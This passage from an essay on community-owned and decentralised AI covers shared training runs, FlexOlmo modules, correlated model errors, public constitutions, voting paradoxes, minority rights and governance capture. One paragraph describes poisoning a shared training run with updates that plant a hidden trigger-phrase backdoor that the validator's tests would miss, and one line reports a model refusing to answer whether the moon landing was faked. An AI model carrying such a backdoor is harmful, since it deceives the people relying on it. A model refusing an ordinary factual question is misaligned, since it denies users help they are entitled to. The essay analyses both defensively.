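|---|---|---|---|---|
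| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved sites | 8,000 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved sites | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 participants, open entry | 1,050 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 volunteer nodes, open entry | 19,000 |

One public supercomputing centre trained Apertus with about thirteen times as much compute as Covenant-72B used. Models newer than Grok 4 have probably widened the gap.

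Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the four. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than Llama 2 on tests of common sense. The team acknowledges that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the two models learned from different data. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so by this comparison shared training has roughly reached the level of a large company three years earlier.

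The run used SparseLoCo, which cut the traffic between participants more than 146-fold. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged results over ordinary internet links in 70 seconds. Calling this "open entry" is generous, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which few schools or language boards could afford. Participants could train Pluralis-8B on much cheaper machines, but it was a far smaller model.

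Size alone is poor evidence of success. Consilience scored 24.2% on the same exam, about what guessing would score on four-option questions. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, which would be a larger run than any in the table. No independent source has confirmed this, and the number of parameters doesn't show how much training the model received. 0G Labs has promised to train the model again in public and release the weights.

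Volunteers can also help after pretraining. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 nodes generated attempted solutions to problems, and a smaller group of machines used the scored attempts to update the model. This work is easier to distribute because volunteers exchange much less data than in pretraining. However, the project started from QwQ-32B, an existing Chinese model, and the organisers did the updating.

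At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in shared training runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies' runs. At those rates, shared training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that volunteer networks could gather enough machines this decade. It estimated that the largest shared runs at the time used up to 6 × 10²³ operations. Neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B has used more than that, so growth may already have slowed.

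### Poisoned updates and free riders

Suppose an attacker joins the Sámi project in the families' place and sends back a weight of 10.00 instead of 0.90. The shared weight jumps from 0.57 to 1.48. If the attacker does this to weights throughout the model, the model stops working. A free rider, who copies another member's update or sends back something that took no effort, does less damage but still receives the model or the payment.

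Covenant-72B faced both problems because strangers could join its training. A program called a validator checks the updates in each round and chooses which ones to use. It tries an update on a small sample of text and measures whether the model's predictions improve. It also compares the improvement on text assigned to the participant who sent the update with the improvement on other text. An honest participant's update should help most with its own text, so an update that helps more with other text gets a negative score, which discourages copying. Finally, the system rescales the updates relative to their median size.

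An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used an average of 16.9. The organisers capped each round at 20 and kept some participants in reserve, so the difference is not the number of participants who cheated.

Limiting the size of updates can also suppress an honest minority's contribution. In the Sámi example, the broadcasters moved the weight by 0.10 and the university moved it by 0.10 in the other direction, so the median movement is 0.10. Cutting every larger movement to 0.10 reduces the attacker's result from 1.48 to 0.54. But the rule can't distinguish an attack from an unusual dialect, so it also cuts the families' honest update from 0.40 to 0.10, and the result is again 0.54.

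The validator's tests are also poorly suited to detecting hidden behaviour. An attacker could send updates that improve ordinary predictions but also teach the model to misbehave when its input contains a rare phrase. The validator tests updates on a small sample of normal text, which probably wouldn't include that phrase.

This makes the validator, and whoever maintains its software, very powerful. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in tokens. In April 2026, the company behind the model left, and The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports its allegation that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves keeps authority over the whole network. Steeves denied the company's claim that he could suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). A project between a few known institutions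 needs less of this checking, because a university that sends poisoned updates can lose its place in the project and its reputation.

### Modules that an owner can take back

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, developed a method that gives data owners more control. In its FlexOlmo model, each owner trains a separate module that others can plug in or remove. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe how it works:

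1. Ai2 trains a public model on public text and gives every owner a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates some of the model's layers and trains the duplicate on its own data. The original stays frozen beside it, so all the modules learn to work with the same partner, and therefore with each other.
3. Each owner also produces a list of numbers that describes its kind of text, starting from an average over its documents.
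4. Whoever assembles the final model plugs in the modules. A router compares each token with the descriptions and sends it to the modules that match best.
5. To withdraw, an owner has its module and description removed. Nobody needs to retrain anything.

An owner's data affect only its own module, so removing the module removes their influence from the model. This is the main exception to the rule that withdrawal comes too late once training has finished. When the team removed the module trained on news, the model got worse at writing news but otherwise changed little. However, the data still influence any system whose operator doesn't delete the module.

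The full model had eight parts and 37 billion parameters. The headline result is an average improvement of 41% over the public model, but the average scores that Shi and colleagues list for the full model show a rise of 24%, from 42.4 to 52.4. Much of the gain came from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and programming, where it rose from 1.1 to 17.2. The public model had evidently learned very little of either, so almost any suitable data would have helped. The team assembled the "closed" datasets itself, partly from public web pages, so no actual owners of private data took part.

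Keeping the data apart did not reduce performance much. In a smaller test with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A model trained on all four datasets together scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much.

A small amount of the owners' data can still leak. When the team gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents, it completed 0.7% of them almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen those documents. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that the router's description starts as the average of the private data, which reveals more when the dataset is small. It proposes mixing in public documents so that the average reveals less. Another successor, *FlexMoRE* (2026), allows much smaller modules, which should make it cheaper to take part.

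Ai2 chose the public model that every module depends on, and if it replaces that model with a better one, all the owners have to retrain their modules. The operator of the combined model decides which modules to include. But each owner can leave with a working model, because it has both its own module and the public model. A site in a DiLoCo run can do the same, because it already holds the whole model, but a contributor to a split model can't.

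### When several models know more than one

FlexOlmo also provides some evidence that a combined model can score higher than any of its parts. On nine multiple-choice tests, the combination scored 70.8, while the public model scored 68.7 and none of the specialised models scored above 64.7.

How the models are combined matters a lot. In the four-dataset test, simply averaging the weights of the separate models produced a score of 39.6, worse than the 42.5 achieved by the mathematics model alone. This makes Mostaque's hope of merging millions of models look less realistic, at least when the models have trained on very different data.

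For a group to beat its best member, the members must know different things, and the group needs some way to tell whose answer to use. FlexOlmo has different data in each module and a router to choose between them. The members' mistakes must also be fairly independent. Suppose n models estimate the same quantity, each with an error variance of σ², and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The variance of the average estimate is

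σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Adding models shrinks only the second term. With ten models, the variance falls to 0.10σ² if ρ is 0, but only to 0.64σ² if ρ is 0.6. At that correlation, the variance stays above 0.60σ² however many models are added. Adding models also doesn't reduce a bias that they all share.

Existing models' errors are strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging the three models would leave 85% of a single model's variance, while averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 would leave 47% of a single person's. Part of the models' correlation may come from surprising events, which make all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

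Multiple-choice questions avoid that difficulty, since models can choose different wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% right, but the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with fifteen models one will sometimes be right by luck. The majority vote counted the weakest model as much as the strongest, so a weighted vote might have done better.

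*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models are more likely to share errors if they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. Accurate models also share more errors than inaccurate ones, so national models may add less to one another as they improve.

Another problem is that giving weaker national models equal weight could easily make a shared intelligence less accurate than its best member. Suppose a leading model has an error variance of σ², a national model's typical error is twice as large, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Averaging the two equally gives a variance of 1.55σ², much worse than the leading model alone. Giving the national model about a tenth of the weight gives 0.96σ², a very small improvement. The group also can't simply defer to each national model on its own country, since GPT-4o outperformed most of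 them even there.

### Would separate cultures make separate mistakes?

Supporters could reply that these studies compared a few companies' models, which all learned from much the same web pages, and that models trained on separate cultural datasets might make more varied mistakes. This is plausible, but it seems that no one has tested it directly. FlexOlmo's datasets don't settle the question because they represent subjects and kinds of writing, such as mathematics and news, rather than cultures.

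The best indirect support comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that models can draw on local facts better in the local language once general fluency is accounted for. A Telugu archive presumably contains information that no English archive does. But most communities can only afford to adapt an existing model, as the Latam-GPT team did. Such models probably keep many of the base model's mistakes, whatever their owners add.

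A world with hundreds of owners could therefore still have what researchers call a monoculture, in which many people rely on systems with the same flaws. If ten employers in ten countries screen applicants with models adapted from the same base, a qualified person whom the first model wrongly rejects may well be rejected by the other nine, even though each employer controls its own weights.

A fair experiment would train ten copies of one base model, each on texts from a different culture, and another ten on random mixtures of the same texts, using equal amounts of text for both groups. If the cultural copies shared fewer mistakes than the mixed copies and did better when combined, local datasets would be useful for more than local purposes. Repeating the experiment with small models trained from scratch would show how much of the similarity between copies comes from the base model.

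## How a community decides what its AI should do

A community that owns a model's weights can change how the model behaves, but its members first have to agree on what they want. They may disagree about whether the model should give political opinions, retell sacred stories or talk about suicide with a teenager. Developers increasingly write rules on such questions in plain language, in a document they call a constitution.

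Anthropic devised Constitutional AI, the best-known way of training a model on a written set of rules. The model answers questions, then criticises and rewrites its answers according to the rules, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. An AI judge then compares further answers using the same rules, and the developers train the model to give the kind of answer the judge prefers. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Living constitutions* that people can read and dispute written rules. The older method, training on thousands of individual human ratings, leaves the values behind those ratings unstated.

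Getting from people's opinions to a model's behaviour takes seven steps, and somebody has discretion at each of them:

| Step | Who usually decides | How the decision can tilt the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | Organisers and survey companies | People they leave out have no say |
| Gathering statements | Organisers, who give examples and moderate | Examples steer people, and moderators delete |
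| Combining votes | Whoever picks the formula | A formula can ignore a minority or give it a veto |
| Writing rules | Editors | A new wording can change the meaning |
| Training | Developers | The AI judge interprets vague rules |
| Checking | Developers | Tests can miss broken rules |
| Revising | The model's owner | The owner can leave the rules as they are |

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, took all but the last of these steps. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues say they believe the result was the first language model fine-tuned on rules gathered from the public.

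They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but the survey company couldn't balance the sample by race. The team screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, so the filter may have excluded a large minority.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that new rules couldn't fulfil, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity.

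To choose among the rest, the team used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2)

If 95% of one group and 90% of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.86. If 98% and 60% agree, the score is 0.59, even though the statement has a large majority overall. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees. The team chose this cut-off because it left 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained, and a document of similar length was less likely to disrupt training. Researchers then merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became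 "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and balance, and on answers that are easy to understand and suit people with disabilities. The public's rules mostly described what the AI should do, while Anthropic's more often described what it should avoid.

The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did about equally well on a broad exam (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and in school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while Anthropic's model refused to answer. Human raters also compared the models, but the paper labels one of their scores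 "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model the raters found safer.

These results are good evidence that different rules produce a somewhat different model, but weaker evidence in favor of public participation, since a company could have written the same rule about disability itself. Huang and colleagues also did not directly measure whether either model followed its rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

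### The Habermas machine

The Habermas machine, an experimental system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new statements for a group, whereas Polis can only select from what people have written. Participants first give their opinions, then one language model drafts several group statements and a second predicts how strongly participants would endorse each one. Participants criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it.

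*Habermolt* (2026) reports that participants in a large British study from 2024 rated an AI system's statements above those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, which incorporated dissenting views as well as the majority's.

A group can accept a statement without believing it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines the AI mediator's aim, "common ground", as what participants accept for the purposes of the conversation. Such acceptance can be enough for a rule about a chatbot. But people may accept a sentence because it is vague, and the AI judge then has to interpret it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the mediator also doesn't inform participants about the subject. Participants who misunderstand how a model works may therefore agree on a rule that can't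 work.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to keep disagreeing. The system could partly meet this objection by reporting both what the group agrees on and what it doesn't, which would give the next meeting an agenda.

### Public input to models in use

Neither experiment required a developer to do anything. OpenAI came closer to changing a product with a survey it describes in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between five and twenty prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The model had already been trained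 on data about human preferences, which may have raised the figure.

Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes, some drafted by researchers and some by AI. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to the website LLMBase, the two things participants wanted that OpenAI didn't adopt were erotica for adults and politically tailored content. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

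The Swiss AI Charter sets out rules for Apertus, a national model, in eleven articles inspired by Swiss traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the Swiss team behind Apertus, drafted the articles themselves and then surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed that chatbots should follow them. This is weak evidence of shared Swiss values, because hardly anyone would oppose "clear, accurate, and useful responses" or want a chatbot to be rude. Respondents ranked collective decision-making among the least important articles.

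The developers used the Charter only for moral, political, social and cultural topics. For the first version, they had Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, read the Charter and score possible answers from 1 to 9. A foreign model's scores therefore determined what Swiss neutrality meant in thousands of cases. Slides by Schlag (2026), who co-leads the project, describe using several open-weight models as judges. Using several reduces the influence of any one, though models often make the same mistakes.

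The team announced in 2025 that it would open the Charter to revision by other institutions and communities. Training of version 2.0 has since begun, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Developers normally train a model's behaviour last, so a revised Charter could still shape how version 2.0 behaves. Since September 2026, people who use Apertus through the assistant Lumo have been able to share anonymised chats with the researchers. The chats show how people use the model but don't give anyone a vote on its rules.

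Switzerland has also tried a more demanding form of participation: in 2025, the EPFL AI Center brought together a diverse panel from French-speaking Switzerland to discuss AI for four full days. The panel addressed its proposals to political authorities and the wider public. A similar panel could go through the Charter and debate cases where two articles conflict, which an eleven-question survey doesn't allow.

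### When every choice loses to another

Suppose a community has to choose one rule for political questions. Under rule A, the AI gives its own judgement. Under rule B, it presents all sides. Under rule C, it declines to answer. Three groups of equal size rank the rules like this:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | Wants as much help as possible |
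| 2 | B | C | A | Fears that the AI will steer voters |
| 3 | C | A | B | Thinks "all sides" gives lies a platform |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. Groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. Each group's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever rule wins, two-thirds of the community would rather have a different one.

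If majorities prefer rule A to B, B to C, and C to A, the chair can choose the winning rule by setting the order of the votes, without breaking any procedure. If the community votes on A against B first and then puts the winner against C, C wins. Starting with B against C makes A the final winner, and starting with C against A makes B the winner.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting methods can't fully solve the problem. Take any method that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for the group. Arrow's theorem shows that it can't meet all of these conditions:

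- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two options.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

A community may still be able to make fair decisions by relaxing one of the theorem's conditions, some of which are easier to give up than others.

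Dropping the first is often reasonable, because people's rankings tend to follow a pattern. If everyone places the rules on the same scale, with B in the middle, and likes a rule less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting can't produce a cycle. In the example, group 3 breaks the pattern by ranking the middle option last. Discussion might persuade its members that B is an acceptable compromise, but nobody can guarantee it.

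Dropping the third condition allows methods such as the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. In the example above, all three rules tie. The method also lets an option that nobody ranks first change the result. If three people rank the rules ABC and two rank them BCA, B wins by seven points to A's six, although three of the five prefer A to B. Without C on the ballot, A wins, so the people who decide which options go on the ballot have considerable power.

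A community can also stop using rankings. Polis asks people whether they agree with each statement separately, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. The difficulty returns when two popular rules conflict in practice. For instance, people may vote both for an AI that is impartial and for one that gives priority to marginalised communities. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

Their participants did agree about most statements. On a typical one, those who took a side split roughly 88 to 12, so cycles are unlikely to affect most rules. But selecting by consensus also removes the statements that divide people, so the constitution gives little guidance on the questions that are hardest to decide. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that previous experiments funded by OpenAI had the same difficulty with polarising issues, as well as problems with rapid shifts in public opinion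 and biased selection of participants.

### A minority within a nation

Giving each culture an AI that reflects its values assumes that each culture has one set of values. The Swiss survey seems to support this only for very general principles. Swiss parties disagree about migration, welfare and foreign policy, so a model that takes a position on these will be closer to some voters than to others. *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024) had ChatGPT answer 30 questions from smartvote, a Swiss service that matches voters with candidates. Of the twelve candidates closest to its answers, seven belonged to the GLP party or its youth wing. A national model could easily have a similar bias toward a different party.

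Minorities face a greater difficulty. Suppose Norway asks 1,000 representative citizens to write rules for its national model, and ten of them are Sámi. One proposed rule would have the model retell any traditional story on request. The other 990 support the rule, but all ten Sámi participants object because some stories belong to particular families or are not meant for strangers.

An ordinary vote passes the rule by 990 to 10. Group-aware consensus may protect the ten no better. If the software puts them in an opinion group of 500, 98% of that group still agrees, and the score is 0.98. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI is a kind of majority rule, and in a case like this the criticism is fair. But if the software puts the ten in their own group, none of that group agrees and the score falls to zero. The number of groups, a technical setting few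 participants would notice, determines whether 1% of the sample has no influence or a veto.

Letting the Sámi parliament decide what the model should do would respect the Sámi as a people, but they don't all agree. A young woman who grew up in Oslo without Sámi-speaking relatives may want the model to tell her Sámi stories because she has nobody else to ask. If her elders outvote her, she is in the minority among the Sámi, who are themselves a minority in Norway.

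Beltoft and colleagues propose recording such disagreements in the constitution. Using Denmark as an example, they would mark each rule as "settled", "contested" or "underdetermined" (deliberately left open). A contested rule would include both the majority's and the minority's versions. The same body would draft both, so that the minority's wasn't badly written. To qualify, a disagreement would have to meet three conditions, the last of which protects the Sámi objectors better than the young woman in Oslo: it must persist after informed discussion, concern values rather than facts, and be shared by a recognisable group.

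When dissents are written down, the next review can adopt them, and people can see if the same group loses every time. The developer still has to decide what the model does until that review. The model could present both views, use the majority's version unless a deployment calls for the other, or refer the question to a human.

### Settings, rights, separate models and exit

A community can also avoid making one decision for everybody, or exclude some decisions from voting. The table shows how four such remedies apply to the Sámi stories.

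| Remedy | What it would do | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Individual settings | Each user decides whether the model retells the stories | Strangers can switch the stories on |
| Rights no vote can override | The model withholds the stories, whatever the majority wants | Someone has to define and interpret the right |
| Several models | A Sámi institution runs a version with its own rules | The national model can still tell the stories |
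| Exit | Sámi users leave the national model | They need a good alternative, and other people keep using the old one |

Settings work best when a choice mainly affects the person who makes it. They could resolve the dispute about political questions, since one user can choose rule A and another rule C. But many people never change a setting, so the default still matters, and OpenAI describes defaults as powerful.

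A right is the better protection when the harm falls on people other than those deciding. It has to be fairly specific, because a general right to "cultural respect" would leave whoever interprets it to settle the same dispute. A long list of rights would leave the public with little to decide.

Separate models suit groups that want different behaviour for their own members, but a small group that can afford to adapt an open-weight model may still lack the staff to maintain it. Letting users leave is the easiest option to offer, and it can put pressure on an owner who needs them. But a national library would feel little pressure if 1% of its users left, and a patient can't easily leave a model that her hospital uses to summarise her records.

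A sensible approach would combine a short list of rights, settings for matters of taste, and votes on everything else. The list of rights would cover the Sámi stories, and a Sámi institution could decide who hears them by running its own model.

### Does consultation change anything without power?

An owner can run a careful consultation and then ignore it. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who studied citizen participation in American cities, described a ladder of participation. On the lowest rungs, officials stage participation to justify decisions they have already made. On the middle rungs, which she called tokenism, they inform and consult people but don't have to act on what they hear. Citizens have real power only at the top. OpenAI's survey and the Swiss survey both belong in the middle. No public vote so far seems to have bound the developer of a widely used model. One objection is that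 if participants can't stop a release or direct any of the budget, their advice will change only what the owner was already willing to change.

Consultation can be useful even when participants have no power to decide. OpenAI changed some of its rules and published the participants' answers, which critics can now compare with its decisions. But these benefits depend on the goodwill of the AI's owner.

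A better approach is to tie the public's decision to something the developer needs. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. After three months of briefings, the council would choose three AI constitutions from candidates submitted by companies, researchers and petitions with at least 100,000 signatures. The federal government would buy only models that follow one of the three. Companies could refuse, but they would lose the contracts.

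This would give citizens much more influence than a survey does, although they would choose between constitutions that others had written. It also requires a reliable test of whether a model follows its constitution, since a company could otherwise adopt one only on paper. A small country has less to offer a company as a customer. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would go further and make a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments, though the assembly would still need a government or company to carry out its decisions.

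Giving citizens more power also makes a process more attractive to people who want to hijack it. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens proposing rules to a committee of 50, half of them developers and half randomly chosen citizens. The committee reliably kept harmful rules out until more than 55% of the citizens were trying to insert them. When three-quarters or more of the citizens acted in bad faith, the committee still succeeded if developers held 75% of the seats, but failed almost completely if they held 25% or less. The simulation assumes that every developer is honest, so it doesn't test what happens when developers act in bad faith. Even with no attackers, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end of a run, because the committee could handle only 20 per round.

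A community that builds its own model can set out in its rules from the start who controls releases. Te Hiku Media's language specialists exercised similar control when they held back the version that garbled Far North speech, although the public had not elected them.

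## Who ends up in control

A community can write sensible rules for its AI and still lose control of it. Capture happens when a party that the formal rules were not meant to put in charge takes effective control, often without anyone breaking those rules. For example, a new government may replace the head of a national library, or an investor may buy most of the coins in a network that gives one vote per coin.

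### Ostrom's eight principles

Elinor Ostrom compared shared pastures, fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries. She found that the lasting ones tended to share eight features that failed ones often lacked. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses these features to classify AI projects in which a defined community shares data, compute, models, benchmarks or energy under its own rules. The table gives an imagined AI example of each feature.

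| Principle | What it requires | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the community shares and who belongs to it | A speech project lists its recordings and the families with a say over them |
| Rules that fit local conditions | What members may take is in proportion to what they give | Hospitals that use the shared chips help to pay for them |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by a rule can help to change it | Artists vote on whether their joint model may produce advertisements |
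| Monitoring | The monitors are members or answer to members | Members can read a log of who has used the model |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences | A university that breaks the licence gets a warning, then a month's suspension |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Members can get a quick local hearing | A panel hears a singer's complaint about a copy of her voice within a week |
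| The right to organise | Outside authorities respect the community's rules | Courts recognise a tribal trust as guardian of its data |
| Nested layers | Local bodies decide local matters within a larger system | Each dialect group approves its own recordings, and a joint council runs the model |

Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, so people can't deplete it the way they can overgraze a shared pasture. Garrido-Merchán argues that the principles for managing shared resources still apply, because the labour needed to clean, document and host a dataset can run short. Compute is more like pasture, since two groups can't use the same chip-hour.

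Ostrom's principles are a guide to which arrangements last, and those aren't always fair. A fishing village may keep its stocks healthy for generations partly by turning newcomers away. Most of the communities Ostrom studied were also fairly small, so their members could watch each other in a way that the users of a national model can't.

### A state-run system

A state-run system usually does well on boundaries, funding and legal recognition, but is weak on collective choice. In Norway, statutes define what the National Library collects, and taxes pay for it. Norwegians can vote out their government, but an election covers many issues, and few people choose a party for its policy on language models. Garrido-Merchán likewise considers public computing programmes strong on monitoring and recognition but weak on collective choice.

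The more serious danger is that the model, the monitors and the courts all belong to the same state. Human Rights Watch documented an extreme case in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). It had a security company reverse engineer an app that police used in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The app fed a regional platform that combined personal records with data from cameras and checkpoints and flagged people for investigation, sometimes for reasons as ordinary as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Police sent some of these people to detention camps. A state-owned company had built the platform, so no foreign vendor could have switched it off in protest.

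A state can censor a model it doesn't own. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer chatbots to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and this includes the private companies that own many of the models. But state ownership removes one possible obstacle to censorship, because a ministry that runs its own model doesn't need to send an outside company an order that the company could challenge or leak.

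The Xinjiang case is weak evidence about Norway, which has independent courts and a free press. It does count against the general claim that national ownership empowers people. A national model protects citizens from foreign companies, but citizens still need other institutions to protect them from whoever runs the model.

### A cooperative or Indigenous trust

A member cooperative or an Indigenous trust fits Ostrom's principles best, at least in theory. The artists in the TRANSFER Data Trust know who belongs and vote on who runs it. Te Hiku Media answers to five tribes, whose members can complain in person.

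A trust's weak points are sanctions and outside recognition. It can exclude a member who breaks its rules, but it can do little to a company abroad unless a court there accepts its claim. Garrido-Merchán finds a similar weakness in groups of hospitals that train models together. They are good at defining membership, monitoring and making joint decisions, but they have few graduated sanctions.

An organisation's own leaders may threaten its members' control more than outsiders do. In 1911, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that democratic organisations turn into oligarchies as they grow, because leaders gain skills, contacts and information that ordinary members lack. Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested this "iron law" in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), using the records of 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write and edit together. As a wiki gained contributors, it became less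 likely to appoint new administrators. Existing administrators did more of the work on pages about the project's rules and reversed more edits by experienced users.

A cooperative with elections and fixed terms might do better than these wikis, but if only 300 of its 10,000 members vote, 151 people can decide for everyone. AI adds another difficulty because few members can judge whether a technical reason for a decision is sound. When Te Hiku's specialists delayed a model that garbled local speech, anyone from the Far North could hear the problem. Members would find it much harder to question a claim that the shared model needs a different base or another month of training.

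### The Intelligent Internet

A token-based network gives power to whoever holds its digital coins. It normally keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, which makes monitoring easy. Software can also penalize rule-breakers automatically. But the community has no stable boundary, because a vote can change hands whenever someone sells a coin.

Mostaque's *Intelligent Internet Whitepaper* is an unusually detailed plan for such a network. He wants to prevent two outcomes, control of AI by a handful of actors and a gradual loss of human agency through convenience. The network would have three layers:

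- The Foundation layer is the shared ledger. It records payments in a currency called Foundation Coins, and digital fingerprints of approved datasets, models and personal accounts.
- The Culture layer gives each jurisdiction its own linked ledger, its own currency and its own rules on matters such as privacy, taxes and where data must stay.
- The Personal layer is on people's own devices. An AI agent there works for the user, and can call a local model, the national provider or an outside service.

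Several bodies would share the work of running it.

| Body | Job | How it gets its position |
|---|---|---|
| National Champions | Run data centres, keep the ledger, give citizens a free daily AI allowance | Put down a deposit of coins, prove their hardware, win approval from the Sentinels |
| Guilds | Prepare medical, legal and language datasets; can veto one over licensing or privacy | Not specified |
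| Guardians, which are AI agents | Sentinels check the network, Advisers report risks, Implementers can pause it | Election every six months, weighted by deposits |
| Oracle Council, fifteen AI agents | Decides what counts as a public benefit and sets the pass marks | Not specified |

The founders would first publish the design and run a public test, and then twelve National Champions would launch the network. Later, the Oracle Council would take over the settings, and the number of Champions would grow towards at least one per country. Until the Council takes over, the founding Champions would jointly control the treasury, which receives part of the new coins. Mostaque sets no date or condition for this handover, so those in control before it can probably decide when it happens.

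### What twelve votes can do

The ledger grows in batches called blocks. A block becomes final when Champions who put down at least two-thirds of the total deposits, known as stakes, sign it. If all twelve Champions have equal stakes, eight must sign, so the ledger stops if five abstain.

Four dishonest Champions can do worse than stop it. When one of them has its turn to propose a block, it prepares two versions that pay the same coins to different people. It sends version A to four honest Champions and version B to the other four. The dishonest four sign both:

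Version A: 4 honest + 4 dishonest = 8 signatures

Version B: 4 honest + 4 dishonest = 8 signatures

Both versions are now final, although they contradict each other. The attack works because any two groups of eight out of twelve share at least 8 + 8 − 12 = 4 members, and here all four are dishonest.

For safety, Mostaque assumes in one chapter that at least two-thirds of the stake behaves honestly, and in another the slightly different condition that less than one-third colludes. Eight honest Champions out of twelve satisfy the first condition but can't prevent the attack. Requiring nine signatures would fix this but would make the ledger easier to stop.

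| Signatures required | Abstentions that stop the ledger | Double signers who can break it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 |

A Champion caught signing two versions would lose its licence and part of its stake. That should deter a business, but it would deter a government less, because a government might value blocking a rival's payments more than keeping its stake.

If 195 countries each had a Champion with an equal stake, the 66 least populous, home to roughly 1% of the world's people, could together stop the ledger. Letting richer Champions put down larger stakes would avoid that, but then a Champion with more than a third of the total could stop the ledger alone.

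### Who certifies the benefit

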